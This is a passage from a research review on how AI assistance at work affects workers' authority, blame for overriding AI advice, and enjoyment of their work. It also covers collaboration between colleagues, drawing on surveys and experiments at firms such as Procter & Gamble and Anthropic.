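### Authority and blame at work

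The learners in these experiments didn't have to justify their choices to anyone, but at work, what people do with AI advice also depends on who can question them about it. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers in healthcare, finance and management who regularly used AI or other automated systems. They distinguish authority, which belongs to whoever issues the decision, from accountability, which falls on whoever has to justify it or bear the consequences.

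The six doctors had both accountability and authority. They made the final decision, and disagreeing with the software was a normal part of their job. The five bank workers had accountability without authority. An automated system approved or refused loans, and the workers had to explain its refusals to customers without knowing the reasons. Two branch managers described applicants whose bankruptcies had followed a medical emergency or a natural disaster. The managers thought the system had missed this context, but they could do little to correct it.

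A recruiting director was in nearly the same position as the invented claims handler. The director's team could reject the AI's recommendation but usually went along with it, because "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending," so the team had less influence in practice than on paper. A crew member at a multinational chain described staff who had more. They had to follow an automated scheduling system, and an inspector came to check that they did, but after each visit they complied for a while and then went back to working as they liked.

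The interviews covered only five or six people from each field, too few to show how common these arrangements are. Each arrangement also came from a different field, so some of the contrast may reflect the difference in standing between doctors and bank staff. But a larger field study points to similar informal influence. Harvard Business Review's *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI Generated Decisions* (2026) describes several years of research in banking, recruitment and biotechnology, where employees rarely passed on AI output unchanged. They reinterpreted, reshaped and sometimes hid it to protect their credibility with the people they had to convince.

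Experiments suggest that the handler's fear of blame is realistic. Kremer, de Véricourt and Nikpayam ran a laboratory study in which some people chose whether to follow an AI recommendation and others, acting as their managers, set their bonuses. According to Workplace Journal's *Research shows workers punished for ignoring AI recommendations even when correct* (2025), managers gave smaller bonuses to people who departed from the AI's advice, even when doing so had led to a better decision. These managers were harsher than the invented employer, who did not penalise successful overrides.

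Juries may react in a similar way. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people judged imaginary lawsuits against radiologists. In one case, the radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. About 56% sided with the patient when the case did not mention AI, compared with half when the AI had also missed the bleeding and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it. Some of that increase is reasonable, since an AI's detection is evidence that the bleeding was visible. But the increase also gives radiologists a reason to agree with an alert that they think is false. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports a later study in which 75% of mock jurors blamed a radiologist who had looked at the scan once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist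 had looked at it twice.

Blame also depends on what the person does instead of following the AI. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked 2,808 people, including 248 German physicians, to judge a doctor whose cancer patient had come to harm. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, American laypeople rated the reasonableness of accepting its advice at 5.45 out of 7 and of rejecting it at 4.74, while the German physicians rated accepting it at 6.03 and rejecting it at 5.31. When the AI had recommended an unusual dose, people considered accepting and rejecting it about equally reasonable. A doctor therefore risks the most blame by departing from both the AI's advice and normal practice. The claims handler would presumably be safer overruling the AI to apply the company's usual rules than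 overruling it to make an exception for an unusual customer.

Following the AI does not always protect people from blame. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, asked about 1,800 people to imagine that a two-member lending team at a bank had made a harmful mistake, without telling them which member caused it. On a 100-point scale, people assigned the human 7 to 14 points more responsibility when the other member was an AI than when it was a person, even when they imagined themselves as the human. This seems to be mainly because they saw the AI as having less freedom to act. Workers may therefore take responsibility for results they had little influence over, and an employer could mistake this for a sign that they are in charge.

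### Asking workers how much involvement they want

The largest survey of how involved workers want to be in their tasks is in *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025). Between January and May 2025, 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations rated 844 tasks from their own jobs. A panel of 52 AI experts rated the same tasks according to what AI could do at the time. Both groups used the five-level Human Agency Scale.

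| Level | Meaning | Answer in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | The AI handles the task on its own | No collaboration needed |
| H2 | The AI needs a little human input to do its best | Limited |
| H3 | Human and AI are equal partners and do better together than either alone | Moderate |
| H4 | The AI needs human input to complete the task | Considerable |
| H5 | The AI cannot function without continuous human involvement | Essential |

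Workers chose a higher level than the experts on 47.5% of tasks, the same level on 26.9%, and a lower level on the remaining quarter. H3, equal partnership, was the most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations, while H5 was the most common only among editors. Workers were not opposed to automation in general. When asked separately whether they wanted an AI to do a task for them completely, they answered positively for 46.1% of tasks.

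Shao and colleagues describe the workers' ratings as the level of involvement workers want, but the question asked how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively". A worker could think an AI needs no help with a task and still want to do it, or at least to decide how it is done. The gap between workers and experts may therefore be partly a disagreement about what AI can do, in which case it should shrink as workers see more capable systems. It should grow instead if workers want to keep their influence for its own sake.

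The scale also measures involvement, which is different from authority. A claims handler who feeds documents to an AI all day and has no say in the payout would be at H4 or H5. General questionnaires about work, such as the Job Diagnostic Survey, cover autonomy, but they measure how much of it people feel they have. To find out what workers want, a survey would need separate questions about who should start the task, make the decision and answer for it.

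Workers may also find it hard to notice that they are losing influence. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Not all cognitive offloading is equal*, surveyed 589 students and early-career workers three times. Those who more often let AI do the core thinking and accepted the result were more likely to report later that they let AI determine which information mattered and what to conclude. Using AI's output as a starting point for their own ideas brought similar immediate benefits, so people would have had little reason to prefer either approach. These are associations between self-reports, and people who already doubted their own judgement may have relied on AI more.

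Reports of well-being measure agency even less directly. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Usage on Affective Work Well-Being*, found that employees who used AI more felt better at work. They explain this through self-determination theory, partly by arguing that AI gives employees more autonomy. But the links they tested were with how meaningful and engaging people found their work, so the result doesn't show whether employees had more say in their work.

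### Counting overrides

A company that records its AI's suggestions can easily count how often workers overrule them, but the count is hard to interpret. An invented example of four claims handlers with 1,000 claims each shows this. Each claim has two possible answers, so overruling a correct suggestion always creates an error.

| Handler | Wrong suggestions | Override rate | Wrong suggestions corrected | Errors left at the end |
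|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with a very accurate AI | 20 | 2% | 20 | 0 |
| Deferential, with a weaker AI | 100 | 2% | 20 | 80 |
| Discerning, with the weaker AI | 100 | 10% | 100 | 0 |
| Overrules at random, with the weaker AI | 100 | 10% | 10 | 180 |

The override rate alone doesn't show how well a handler is judging the advice. A 2% rate can mean that the advice is good or that the handler is deferring to it, and a 10% rate can reflect excellent judgement or no judgement at all. A handler who overrules the advice at random has a good deal of influence over the outcome but makes it worse.

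When people override an AI, they often make the decision worse. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who decided on bail with the help of an algorithm. When they overruled it, 90% of the judges made less accurate decisions than the algorithm would have, and most did no better than chance. An employer may therefore have a good reason to discourage overrides. But a rule that discourages all overrides equally would also discourage people like the other 10% of judges, whose overrides were at least as accurate as the algorithm.

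*Learning from Disagreement* (2026) cites a review in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of the medication alerts they received. The article argues that an override is a valuable record of what an expert would rather do for a particular patient, whereas most people take high override rates as evidence that the alerts are poor or that clinicians are tired of them. Either could be true of any given alert, and the record doesn't show which, because a doctor who dismisses an alert after checking the patient's history leaves the same record as one who dismisses it by reflex.

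Override rates can also change over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes research by Stevenson on judges in Kentucky, who at first adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations but later drifted back towards their earlier practice. Counting overrides only in the first months would have overstated the tool's lasting influence.

Researchers learn more by measuring separately how often people overrule the AI when it is wrong and how often they do so when it is right. This requires knowing the correct answer, so researchers sometimes plant errors. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts student work with deliberately inaccurate scores, and told them that either a person or an AI had produced the score. When the score was too harsh, the experts' revised marks were 22% further from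 the correct mark if they had been told that the score came from an AI rather than a person. The work and the score were identical in both cases, so the difference must come from the label, not the quality of the advice.

Planted errors would still not show why the hypothetical claims handler accepts a wrong suggestion. The handler may have missed the mistake, or seen it and decided that correcting it was not worth the trouble. An employer could find out by no longer requiring a randomly chosen group of handlers to justify overrides in writing, or by also requiring a written justification for a random sample of accepted suggestions. If overrides of wrong suggestions then rose, the handlers had been noticing mistakes without correcting them. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends reviewing individual cases alongside the rates, and checking that people have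 enough time to use their authority.

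## Enjoyment and meaning in AI-assisted work

A claims handler may find the job dull despite having the time and authority to overrule an AI, or like it despite having almost no say. Surveys of how people feel about their work often use "satisfaction" for several different feelings.

### Enjoyment, motivation, satisfaction and meaning

Momentary enjoyment is how pleasant a task feels while a person is doing it. Intrinsic motivation is wanting to do the task for its own sake, so a person who has it might carry on without pay or supervision. Job satisfaction is contentment with the job as a whole, including the pay and the hours. Meaning is the sense that the work and one's own part in it matter.

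In an invented example, a claims handler spends the afternoon approving payouts that an AI has calculated. The claims are simple, and the handler can listen to music. They may enjoy the afternoon and be satisfied with a secure job. But if they approve every payout and suspect that they could stop reading the claims without anyone noticing, the work has little meaning, and they would hardly do it for its own sake. A survey that asked only about satisfaction would count this person as a success for the software.

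In an experiment by Lee, Yin and Jia (2026), 269 people did a writing task by hand, in active collaboration with AI, or by copying and pasting the AI's text. According to HR Dive, people who copied felt 20% less ownership of the result than those who wrote by hand, and rated the meaning of the work and their own ability 10% lower. Yet they enjoyed the task more and were more satisfied with the outcome. These are self-reports about a short task, and copying is more passive than most work that involves approving AI output.

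Pleasant approval work may also become boring. *Perceptions of Control Influence Feelings of Boredom* found, in experiments that did not involve AI, that people were more bored when they felt they had either very little control or a great deal of it. Low control seemed to bore people mainly when they saw no chance of gaining more. A handler might be bored because they can never change the payouts, or because they have mastered the job and have nothing left to learn.

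Job satisfaction can combine improvements in some parts of a job with losses in others. Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026), in *AI in the Workplace*, distinguish decent work, which includes fair pay, reasonable hours and security, from meaningful work. They asked 24 people how AI might change their jobs. IT and healthcare workers expected better hours but less respect, because others would assume AI did most of the work. Restaurant and bar staff expected no improvement in their hours but thought working with AI would raise their status. Each person was predicting the effects of an AI they imagined, and few of the restaurant and bar staff had tried AI.

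### Questionnaires and work diaries

Researchers can measure intrinsic motivation by asking people to rate their reasons for doing something. In *Made in the Image of the Creator?*, Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg (2026) asked 201 American adults to recall one creative work they had made alone and one they had made with AI. For each work, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they had been motivated by six intrinsic reasons, such as "To grow and learn new things", and six extrinsic ones, such as "To earn money". Intrinsic motivation averaged 4.93 for the work made alone and 4.08 for the work made with AI. When they repeated the study with 250 British adults, the averages were 4.81 and 4.21.

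The difference is consistent, but AI may not have caused it. People chose which projects to use AI for, and they may have used it for the ones they already cared less about. The questionnaire also includes the reason "To express my true self", which is closer to authenticity than to enjoyment. Most of the works were unpaid, so the results may not apply to jobs.

Recalling a project months later is also different from reporting how it feels at the time. Researchers can rely less on memory by asking a few short questions repeatedly during the working day. In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment*, Brandebusemeyer, Zunic and colleagues (2026) studied 22 developers at the software company SAP, who logged 445 tasks over three working days. For each task, the developers recorded whether they had used AI and whether it had helped, and rated how mentally demanding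 the task was and how productive they felt. The task log did not include a question about enjoyment, but adding one would have been enough to cover it.

In a questionnaire filled in before the diaries, the developers mostly agreed that AI made their work less strenuous, with an average of 4.05 out of 5. In the diaries, however, they rated coding and other development tasks as more demanding when they used AI (4.72) than when they did not (4.14). They may have used AI for harder tasks, but the questionnaire alone would not have shown that the assisted tasks felt more demanding.

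Diaries also show how much feelings vary from one task to the next. Among tasks of the same broad type, only about 18% of the variation in ratings came from differences between developers. The rest came from differences between tasks the same developer did, which a single questionnaire cannot capture.

Enjoyment and meaning are feelings, so researchers have to ask people about them. They can check the answers against behaviour, for example by giving people free time after a task and recording whether they continue it. Self-reports are a bigger problem when people estimate how long they worked or how much they produced, which researchers could have measured directly.

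### The Job Diagnostic Survey

Richard Hackman and Greg Oldham published the Job Diagnostic Survey in 1975 to find out which features of a job make it motivating. Workers rate five features of their job from 1 to 7. The scores in the table are for an invented claims handler.

| Feature | Meaning | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Skill variety | How many different skills the job requires | 4 |
| Task identity | How far the worker completes a whole piece of work | 3 |
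| Task significance | How much the work affects other people | 5 |
| Autonomy | How freely the worker decides how to do the job | 4 |
| Feedback | How clearly the worker learns how well they have done | 3 |

Hackman and Oldham combined the ratings into a motivating potential score:

Motivating potential = (skill variety + task identity + task significance) ÷ 3 × autonomy × feedback

The first three ratings average 4, so the handler's job scores 4 × 4 × 3 = 48. Halving autonomy to 2 halves the score to 24, but halving skill variety to 2 reduces it only to 40, because skill variety is averaged with two other features. In Hackman and Oldham's theory, the three averaged features make work feel meaningful, autonomy makes people feel responsible for the result, and feedback lets them know what the result was. Hackman and Oldham multiplied the terms because they believed that a job motivates people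 only if it provides all three experiences.

The formula gives a way to compare designs for an AI assistant. Suppose an assistant takes over the checks on each claim, which reduces skill variety from 4 to 2, but also tells the handler which past payouts turned out to be wrong, which raises feedback from 3 to 4. The score rises from 48 to about 53, so on this measure the job becomes more motivating even though the handler uses fewer skills. If the same assistant also reduced autonomy from 4 to 3, the score would fall to 40.

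Critics object that multiplying does not improve the predictions, and reviews of later studies found that adding the five ratings predicted people's responses to their jobs better than the formula did. Multiplying also magnifies mistakes in the ratings. If the handler rated autonomy at 5 instead of 4 by mistake, the score would rise from 48 to 60.

The results also depend on where the scale starts, which is arbitrary. A second job that scored 7 on everything except feedback, where it scored 1, would have a motivating potential of 7 × 7 × 1 = 49, slightly above the handler's 48. If the scale ran from 0 to 6, every rating would be one point lower. The second job would then score 0 and the handler's job 18, reversing their order even though neither job had changed. An employer studying the effects of an AI tool would therefore do better to report the five ratings separately.

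Workers' ratings can also depend on what colleagues say about the job and on the order of the questions. Hackman and Oldham wrote a second form so that supervisors or outside observers could rate the same job. If workers reported less autonomy after an AI tool arrived but observers saw no change, the employer would have reason to investigate how people were using the tool.

### Stories that students only approved

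In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, Hosanagar and Ahn (2026) had 285 students write a 1,000-word story without AI on one day and another with ChatGPT 3.5 on a second day. For the second story, they randomly assigned each student to one of three ways of dividing the work.

| Design | Ideas and outline | Drafting and editing |
|---|---|---|
| Human Confirmation | AI produces, student approves or rejects | AI produces, student approves or rejects |
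| Human Creativity | Student works alone | AI produces, student approves or rejects |
| Copilot | Student and AI work together | Student and AI work together |

Students who only approved the AI's work were less satisfied with the process than students in the other two groups. They also saved no time relative to those groups, although the times were self-reported. Their rating of how much flexibility the process gave them fell from 5.10 out of 7 on the first day to 4.31 on the second. However, Hosanagar and Ahn found that the differences between this change and those in the other groups could easily have been due to chance.

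Two fellow students and two outside raters scored each story, so the evidence on quality does not depend on self-report. On a 7-point scale, the change in overall quality from the first day to the second was 0.43 points less favourable under Human Confirmation than under Copilot (p = 0.007). The gap between Human Confirmation and Human Creativity was 0.27 points, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.079). Having people only approve the AI's work thus had no visible advantage in this experiment, even for an employer who cared only about output.

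The students also wrote essays about the experience. One in the approval group felt "super removed from the content of the story", and another described a result they were "far from proud of". A language model sorted the essays by theme, and a person checked a fifth of them. Students in the approval group expressed less pride and a weaker sense of partnership with the AI. The difference in partnership remained significant after a correction for testing ten themes, but the difference in pride fell just short of significance.

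Everyone wrote without AI first, so changes between the two days, such as the 36% fall in average writing time, may partly reflect practice, tiredness or the novelty of ChatGPT. Comparisons between the three groups are less affected, because all of them did the tasks in the same order. The approval condition was also unusually strict, since Hosanagar and Ahn told students in it not to contribute any ideas.

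ChatGPT 3.5 was far weaker than current models, which makes the results harder to apply today. Hosanagar and Ahn attribute the differences in satisfaction to people's wish to exercise judgement and feel that the work is theirs, so they expect the differences to last. But students in the approval group also called the AI's writing "generic" and "flat", and people may simply dislike approving bad stories, which a better model could fix.

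Better AI might also make people feel less needed. *The New Social Image* (Ghosh et al., 2026) showed 50 people videos of a team meeting that included an AI. People generally rated their ownership of the work, its meaning and their job satisfaction higher when the AI was less competent or took less initiative. But they were judging an imagined workplace, and might feel differently if they had to correct an incompetent AI every day.

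A larger experiment also suggests that it matters who does the creative part. In the study, described by Brookings, 1,511 people in the United States and 2,117 in the Netherlands helped with a slogan to encourage people to drink more water. Before seeing any slogans, they rated the task's meaningfulness at about 5 out of 7. When they thought AI had done the creative work, they found the task less meaningful and put in less effort.

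### Returning to work without AI

Workers often use AI for some tasks and not for others, so an assistant could affect how they feel about the work they still do alone. Lee, Yin and Jia tested this by giving everyone a second writing task to do without AI. People who had copied from the AI on the first task lost their earlier gains in enjoyment and satisfaction. Those who had actively collaborated with it gave ratings similar to those of people who had worked alone from the start.

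Carson and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment with a similar result by Wu and colleagues (not the Wu and colleagues who ran the logic-puzzle experiment). Intrinsic motivation later fell more, and boredom rose more, among people who had used AI than among people who had relied on their own effort.

Writing by hand may feel slow to someone who has just watched an AI do it in seconds. Liu and colleagues suggested a similar explanation for why people gave up on fractions. Another possible explanation comes from self-determination theory. Zhu and colleagues argue that letting AI make the main decisions can make people feel that their own input is unimportant and that they could not do the task alone. Their survey measured motivation but not whether people felt less autonomous or competent, so this explanation remains untested.

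It is also unclear how long the effect lasts. Lee, Yin and Jia's whole experiment took only 20 to 30 minutes, according to Penn State. An effect caused by contrast with the previous task might fade within an hour, while one caused by a lower opinion of one's own ability might last longer. A delayed retest would help tell the two causes apart, as it does with skill. An employer that surveys people only during assisted work might record a gain in enjoyment and miss a loss later in the day.

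AI does not always make people enjoy a task less or find it less meaningful. In Contractor and Reyes' essay experiment, students with access to AI reported enjoying their learning more. They also spent less of their time writing and more reading and searching for information. Zhang and colleagues' employee survey also linked AI use with feeling better at work, although people who already liked their jobs may have been keener to try AI.

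### Whether AI removes the dull work

The main reason to expect AI to make work more enjoyable is that it could take over the dull parts and leave people more time for the rest. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 South Korean workers to examine this. Respondents listed their main tasks, said which ones gave them a sense of achievement, and estimated how AI had changed the time each one took and how much they produced.

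People who had used AI in the previous week said it had cut their working time by 3.8% on average. The time saved had almost no correlation with change in output (0.008), so they did not generally use it to produce more. Suh and Oh conclude that workers mostly spent it on leisure during working hours. That may well be good for them, but it doesn't necessarily make their work more interesting.

The share of work time that people spent on tasks they found fulfilling rose in some occupations and fell in others. This share can rise without people doing any more fulfilling work. If someone spends 20 hours a week on fulfilling tasks and 20 on dull ones, and AI saves five of the dull hours, which they take as leisure, the share rises from 50% to 57%.

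AI reduced the time spent on problem-solving and data analysis the most, by 11.8%, followed by developing educational materials, by 9.8%. These tasks are not obviously drudgery. Some people enjoy them and others do not, so the same time saving could improve one person's job and make another's worse.

Workers who saved more time reported a larger improvement in job satisfaction, even after Suh and Oh accounted for changes in output. But the association was small. The average time saving of 3.8% corresponds to an improvement of about 0.15 points on a scale from −5 to +5. All the data in this study were self-reported, including hours and output. Workers who liked AI may have overestimated how much time it saved them, which would create a link between reported time savings and satisfaction even if saving time had no effect on satisfaction.

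The SAP developers' ratings are stronger evidence that AI helps with dull work, but not that it makes work more fulfilling. All 22 agreed that AI was helpful for monotonous tasks, with an average rating of 4.50 out of 5, and 16 were satisfied or very satisfied with it. But when Brandebusemeyer and colleagues asked whether AI made them feel more fulfilled in their work, the average was 2.91, and ten disagreed. The developers may have been glad to get rid of tedious tasks without finding the remaining work more meaningful.

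These ratings are self-reports from a small group at one company. Brandebusemeyer and colleagues also had screen recordings of the developers doing set tasks, so their evidence on speed is firmer. Developers finished faster when they used only the AI's suggestions in the code or only its chat window, but not when they used both on the same task. They chose how to use the AI, so differences in task difficulty may partly explain this result.

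Removing easy work can also make a job less satisfying. Ghosh and colleagues cite research by Waardenburg on an organisation that automated its simple customer service requests. Employees found their work more meaningful because they spent more time giving customers emotional support. But they were less satisfied, because the simple requests had let them "take a breather" between difficult conversations.

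## Collaboration: what happens to help between colleagues

Collaboration here means people working with and helping one another. Software companies also use the word for a person working with an AI, but someone can do that while hardly speaking to colleagues. Self-determination theory counts connection with others (relatedness) as a basic need, and people learn much of their job from one another.

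Suppose a claims handler doubts that a storm cut off a customer's power for two days, and asks a colleague who knows the area. The colleague's answer gives the handler information, and if the colleague also explains how to judge such claims, the handler gets mentoring too. The conversation strengthens the social tie between them, so either will find it easier to ask the other next time. If they agree that the claim looks sound, they share some responsibility for paying it. The colleague also learns that doubtful claims are coming in from that area.

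An AI can answer the same question, and may explain the answer well enough to teach the handler something. But the colleague never hears about the claim, the two handlers don't get to know each other better, and nobody shares the blame if the payment is wrong. Nyilasy and colleagues' lending experiment suggests that people would hold the handler more responsible for a mistake made with an AI than for one made with a colleague. Asking the AI may still be sensible for the handler, because the handler gets a quick answer and much of the loss falls on other people.

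### Why people might ask each other less

*AI-Induced Social Erosion* (Chow, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a "help-seeker's dilemma", in which people weigh the benefit of help against looking less competent, taking up a colleague's time and owing a favour. Asking a chatbot privately avoids all three drawbacks, but colleagues come to trust each other partly by exchanging favours.

Chow and colleagues tested whether using AI on a task makes people less inclined to involve a colleague afterwards. They asked 248 American knowledge workers to imagine about ten short scenarios each, most with AI and one or two without. Participants rated from 1 to 5 whether they would value, seek and use a colleague's feedback. The ratings averaged 0.24 points lower when the scenario involved AI.

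The fall was largest for brainstorming (0.41 points), followed by getting feedback on a piece of work (0.26). The fall for looking up information was only 0.12, which could easily be chance. Some participants said they would rather not bother colleagues with such questions anyway. The larger falls for brainstorming and feedback are some evidence against the hope that AI will take over the trivial questions and leave people to discuss the interesting ones.

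Whether the AI assisted with the task or did all of it made no significant difference to the ratings, but they were 0.31 points lower when people used the AI privately than when they used it in a shared workspace, where colleagues could see the conversation. The AI scenarios were split about evenly between private and shared use, so compared with no AI, private use must have lowered the ratings by roughly 0.39 points and shared use by about 0.09. Participants explained that in a shared workspace a colleague would already know the background and could see that they had tried.

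Participants said what they would do in an imaginary office, so nobody knows how many real conversations a quarter of a point represents. They saw the scenarios one after another and may have guessed what the researchers were looking for. Chow and colleagues also recruited only people who used AI regularly and did not distrust it.

### A day of product development at Procter & Gamble

In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI can stand in for a colleague on real work. The paper first appeared in 2025 and reports a 2024 experiment with 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. In a one-day online workshop, the professionals developed ideas for products, packaging or marketing that their own business units needed. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without a chatbot based on GPT-4.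 Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side, as early product teams at the company usually do.

Expert evaluators scored the proposals without knowing who had written them or how. Participants rated their own emotions before and after the task. The table gives each group's difference from people who worked alone without AI, in standard deviations.

| Way of working | Proposals | Quality | Positive emotions | Negative emotions |
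|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no AI | 154 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pair, no AI | 115 | +0.24 | +0.27 | +0.14 |
| Alone, with AI | 155 | +0.37 | +0.46 | −0.23 |
| Pair, with AI | 126 | +0.39 | +0.64 | −0.24 |

One person with AI did about as well as two people without it, and adding a second person to someone who already had AI barely raised average performance. But a company that halved its teams for this reason would probably lose some of its best ideas. About 15% of proposals from pairs with AI ranked in the top tenth, compared with about 8% from individuals with AI, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.061).

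Pairs without AI also seemed better at judging their own ideas. Everyone drafted five ideas and chose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about half the time, while people with AI, alone or in pairs, did so about 37% of the time. People with AI still ended up with better ideas, because they had better ones to choose from. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that a human partner is more likely to disagree, whereas AI tends to agree.

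The positive emotions were enthusiasm, energy and excitement, and the negative ones were anxiety, frustration and distress. These emotions don't show whether people became closer to their colleagues. Participants had also signed up partly to learn about generative AI, so those who had to work without it may have found the day less exciting.

Most partners did not know each other, and they worked together for one day, so the experiment could not measure mentoring, which takes months, or whether partners later turned to each other for help. A commercial specialist who spends a day with an engineer may learn what is technically possible and use it in the next project. To find out whether AI replaces this learning, researchers would have to follow the same people through later projects and see what they could do without the AI or the partner.

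### Bridging specialisms

The experiment also provides some of the best evidence that AI could help collaboration. Without AI, research staff working alone proposed more technical solutions and commercial staff proposed more commercial ones. With AI, this difference disappeared. Someone who already understands the basics of the other department's work can have a better conversation when the two departments meet, but they might also decide the meeting is unnecessary. A one-day experiment can't show which will happen.

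In *The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025), people at a large British firm attempted the core tasks of another occupation. AI narrowed their gap with the specialists more when they came from a neighbouring occupation than from a distant one, and more for conceptualising the work than for carrying it out. If that holds elsewhere, people using AI will be able to sketch a plan in an unfamiliar field but will still need a specialist to execute it.

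### What Anthropic's staff said

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*. Staff commonly reported taking questions to the company's AI model, Claude, before asking a colleague. One said Claude had reduced their dependence on their team by 80%, but that the remaining 20% was crucial. A senior engineer was sad that "more junior people don't come to me with questions as often", but thought they got better answers and learned faster.

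About half reported no change in how their team collaborated. Some were glad not to take up colleagues' time. There were also signs that AI brought people together. One engineer described replacing a couple of weeks of building and scheduling meetings with a session of a couple of hours where colleagues gave feedback on the spot.

Another employee said that they asked far more questions than before and that 80% to 90% went to Claude. They may still ask colleagues as many questions as they used to, because their total rose. Someone who used to ask colleagues ten questions a week and now asks 50 in total still asks colleagues ten if 80% go to Claude, but five if 90% do. Researchers need these counts, not just the share, to tell whether people talk to each other less.

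Anthropic did not have those counts. It analysed 200,000 transcripts of staff using its coding tool, but these do not include conversations between colleagues. The survey responses were not anonymous, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to take part. Anthropic also doubts that the findings generalise, because its staff had earlier access to better tools than most workers.

Fortune (2026) reports that the concern came up again later, when the team behind the coding tool felt that working with AI agents so much "could start being a lonely experience". Anthropic introduced hackathons and lunches where staff program in pairs. A member of the team said both were successful but gave no measurements.

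Surveys elsewhere describe similar changes, but they are best treated as opinion. SmarterArticles' *AI at Work* (2026) reports that 49% of just over 1,000 American desk workers surveyed by BetterUp Labs and the Stanford Social Media Lab said teammates came to them less often because those teammates went to AI first. Respondents can notice that fewer people ask them questions, but they can't see whether those people asked AI instead. HRreview's *ChatGPT at three is reshaping how work gets done* reports that 32% of workers in a software company's study said they had spoken to colleagues less since they started using generative AI.

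*AI can weaken relationships between people* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes a finding, apparently from the BetterUp survey, that people who turned to AI more in place of teammates trusted each other less and coordinated worse. Low trust could instead be the cause, since people who don't trust their teammates have a good reason to ask an AI.

### Records of who works with whom

Work records don't depend on people's impressions, but their results so far are mixed. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, by Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, reports a six-month experiment with 6,000 workers at various companies, half of whom received an AI tool built into their email, document and meeting software. Those who used it spent three fewer hours a week on email, a fall of 25%, but there was no similar change in time spent in meetings.

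This finding gives little support to the idea that people will spend the time AI saves on one another, at least in scheduled meetings. It also doesn't show that they helped each other less, because they may have spent less time on email by reading and writing faster, not by exchanging fewer messages. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), which studied the same tool, notes that most of the workers' colleagues did not have it. A worker can change how they answer email without anyone else, but shortening a meeting takes everyone's agreement.

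*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* summarises a less encouraging result from Hoffmann and colleagues, who studied 187,489 developers on GitHub. Those with AI did more coding and less project management, and worked with far fewer people. But GitHub records work on shared code, so fewer collaborators there could mean that developers lost useful discussions, or that they no longer had to wait for someone else to fix a small problem.

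The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *GenAI adoption increases the density of knowledge and collaboration networks* (Büchsenschuss, Koch-Bayram and colleagues, 2026), a randomised experiment with 316 employees in 42 teams at a European technology services firm. Some employees received an assistant customised with the firm's own knowledge, while the others worked as usual. After three months, those with the assistant had more connections within the firm and exchanged knowledge more often. Technical support staff gained more than sales staff as sources of knowledge, while sales staff had the larger increase in completed projects.

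The researchers propose that AI frees time for collaboration and makes people more worth consulting. Alternatively, employees without the assistant may have gone to colleagues who had it, in which case the gain would disappear once everyone had it. How likely this is depends on the randomisation, which the paper's two abstracts describe differently. In one, the researchers randomised members of teams, while in the other, titled *The Impact of Generative AI Adoption on Organizational Networks*, they randomised whole teams. Randomising whole teams would make this explanation less likely, because close colleagues would all have the assistant or all lack it.

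This result is consistent with Chow and colleagues' scenarios. People may want less help with each task but still talk to more colleagues because they take on more projects. A three-month experiment in a real firm deserves more weight than imagined scenarios as evidence about the number of connections. But a growing network can include many quick exchanges and very little mentoring.

### Measuring help, and what it costs in privacy

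No single measure covers every part of collaboration, and each one gives employers or researchers information that workers may prefer to keep private.

| Measure | What it can show | What it misses | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs of consultations by email and chat | Who contacts whom, and how often | Help given in person | Reveals who is isolated and who asks a lot of questions |
| Network survey | Whom people ask for help, and who asks them | Contacts that people forget | People must name colleagues, who may not have agreed to take part |
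| Diary of time spent mentoring | Hours spent explaining or reviewing work together | Whether the learner learned anything | Can reveal which trainees are struggling |
| Questionnaire on help given and received | Whether people feel they still give and get help | Who helped whom | Low if anonymous, but nobody can then check one person's answers against another's |

*The Effects of Enterprise Social Media on Communication Networks* (2025) shows how much logs can capture. The researchers used everything that employees at the companies studied wrote and read in Microsoft's email, chat and internal social media. For each week, they drew a network with an arrow from one employee to another if the second had read something the first wrote. They also separated one-to-one messages from those with more participants. The arrows have a direction, so the same method could show who gives information and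 who receives it.

However, an arrow could stand for a lunch invitation, so it doesn't show that anyone helped. To count requests for help, a person or program has to read the messages, which is far more intrusive than recording the sender, recipient and time. An employer could protect privacy by keeping only weekly totals for each team, but in a team of three, people could probably still guess who was behind a change. Workers who know about the logging may also take their questions elsewhere, and the log would then show fewer requests even if people asked for help as often as before.

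Shared AI workspaces did best in Chow and colleagues' scenarios, but they have a similar drawback because they let colleagues see every question a person would have been embarrassed to ask them. An assistant that refers the user to a suitable colleague would reveal less to colleagues.

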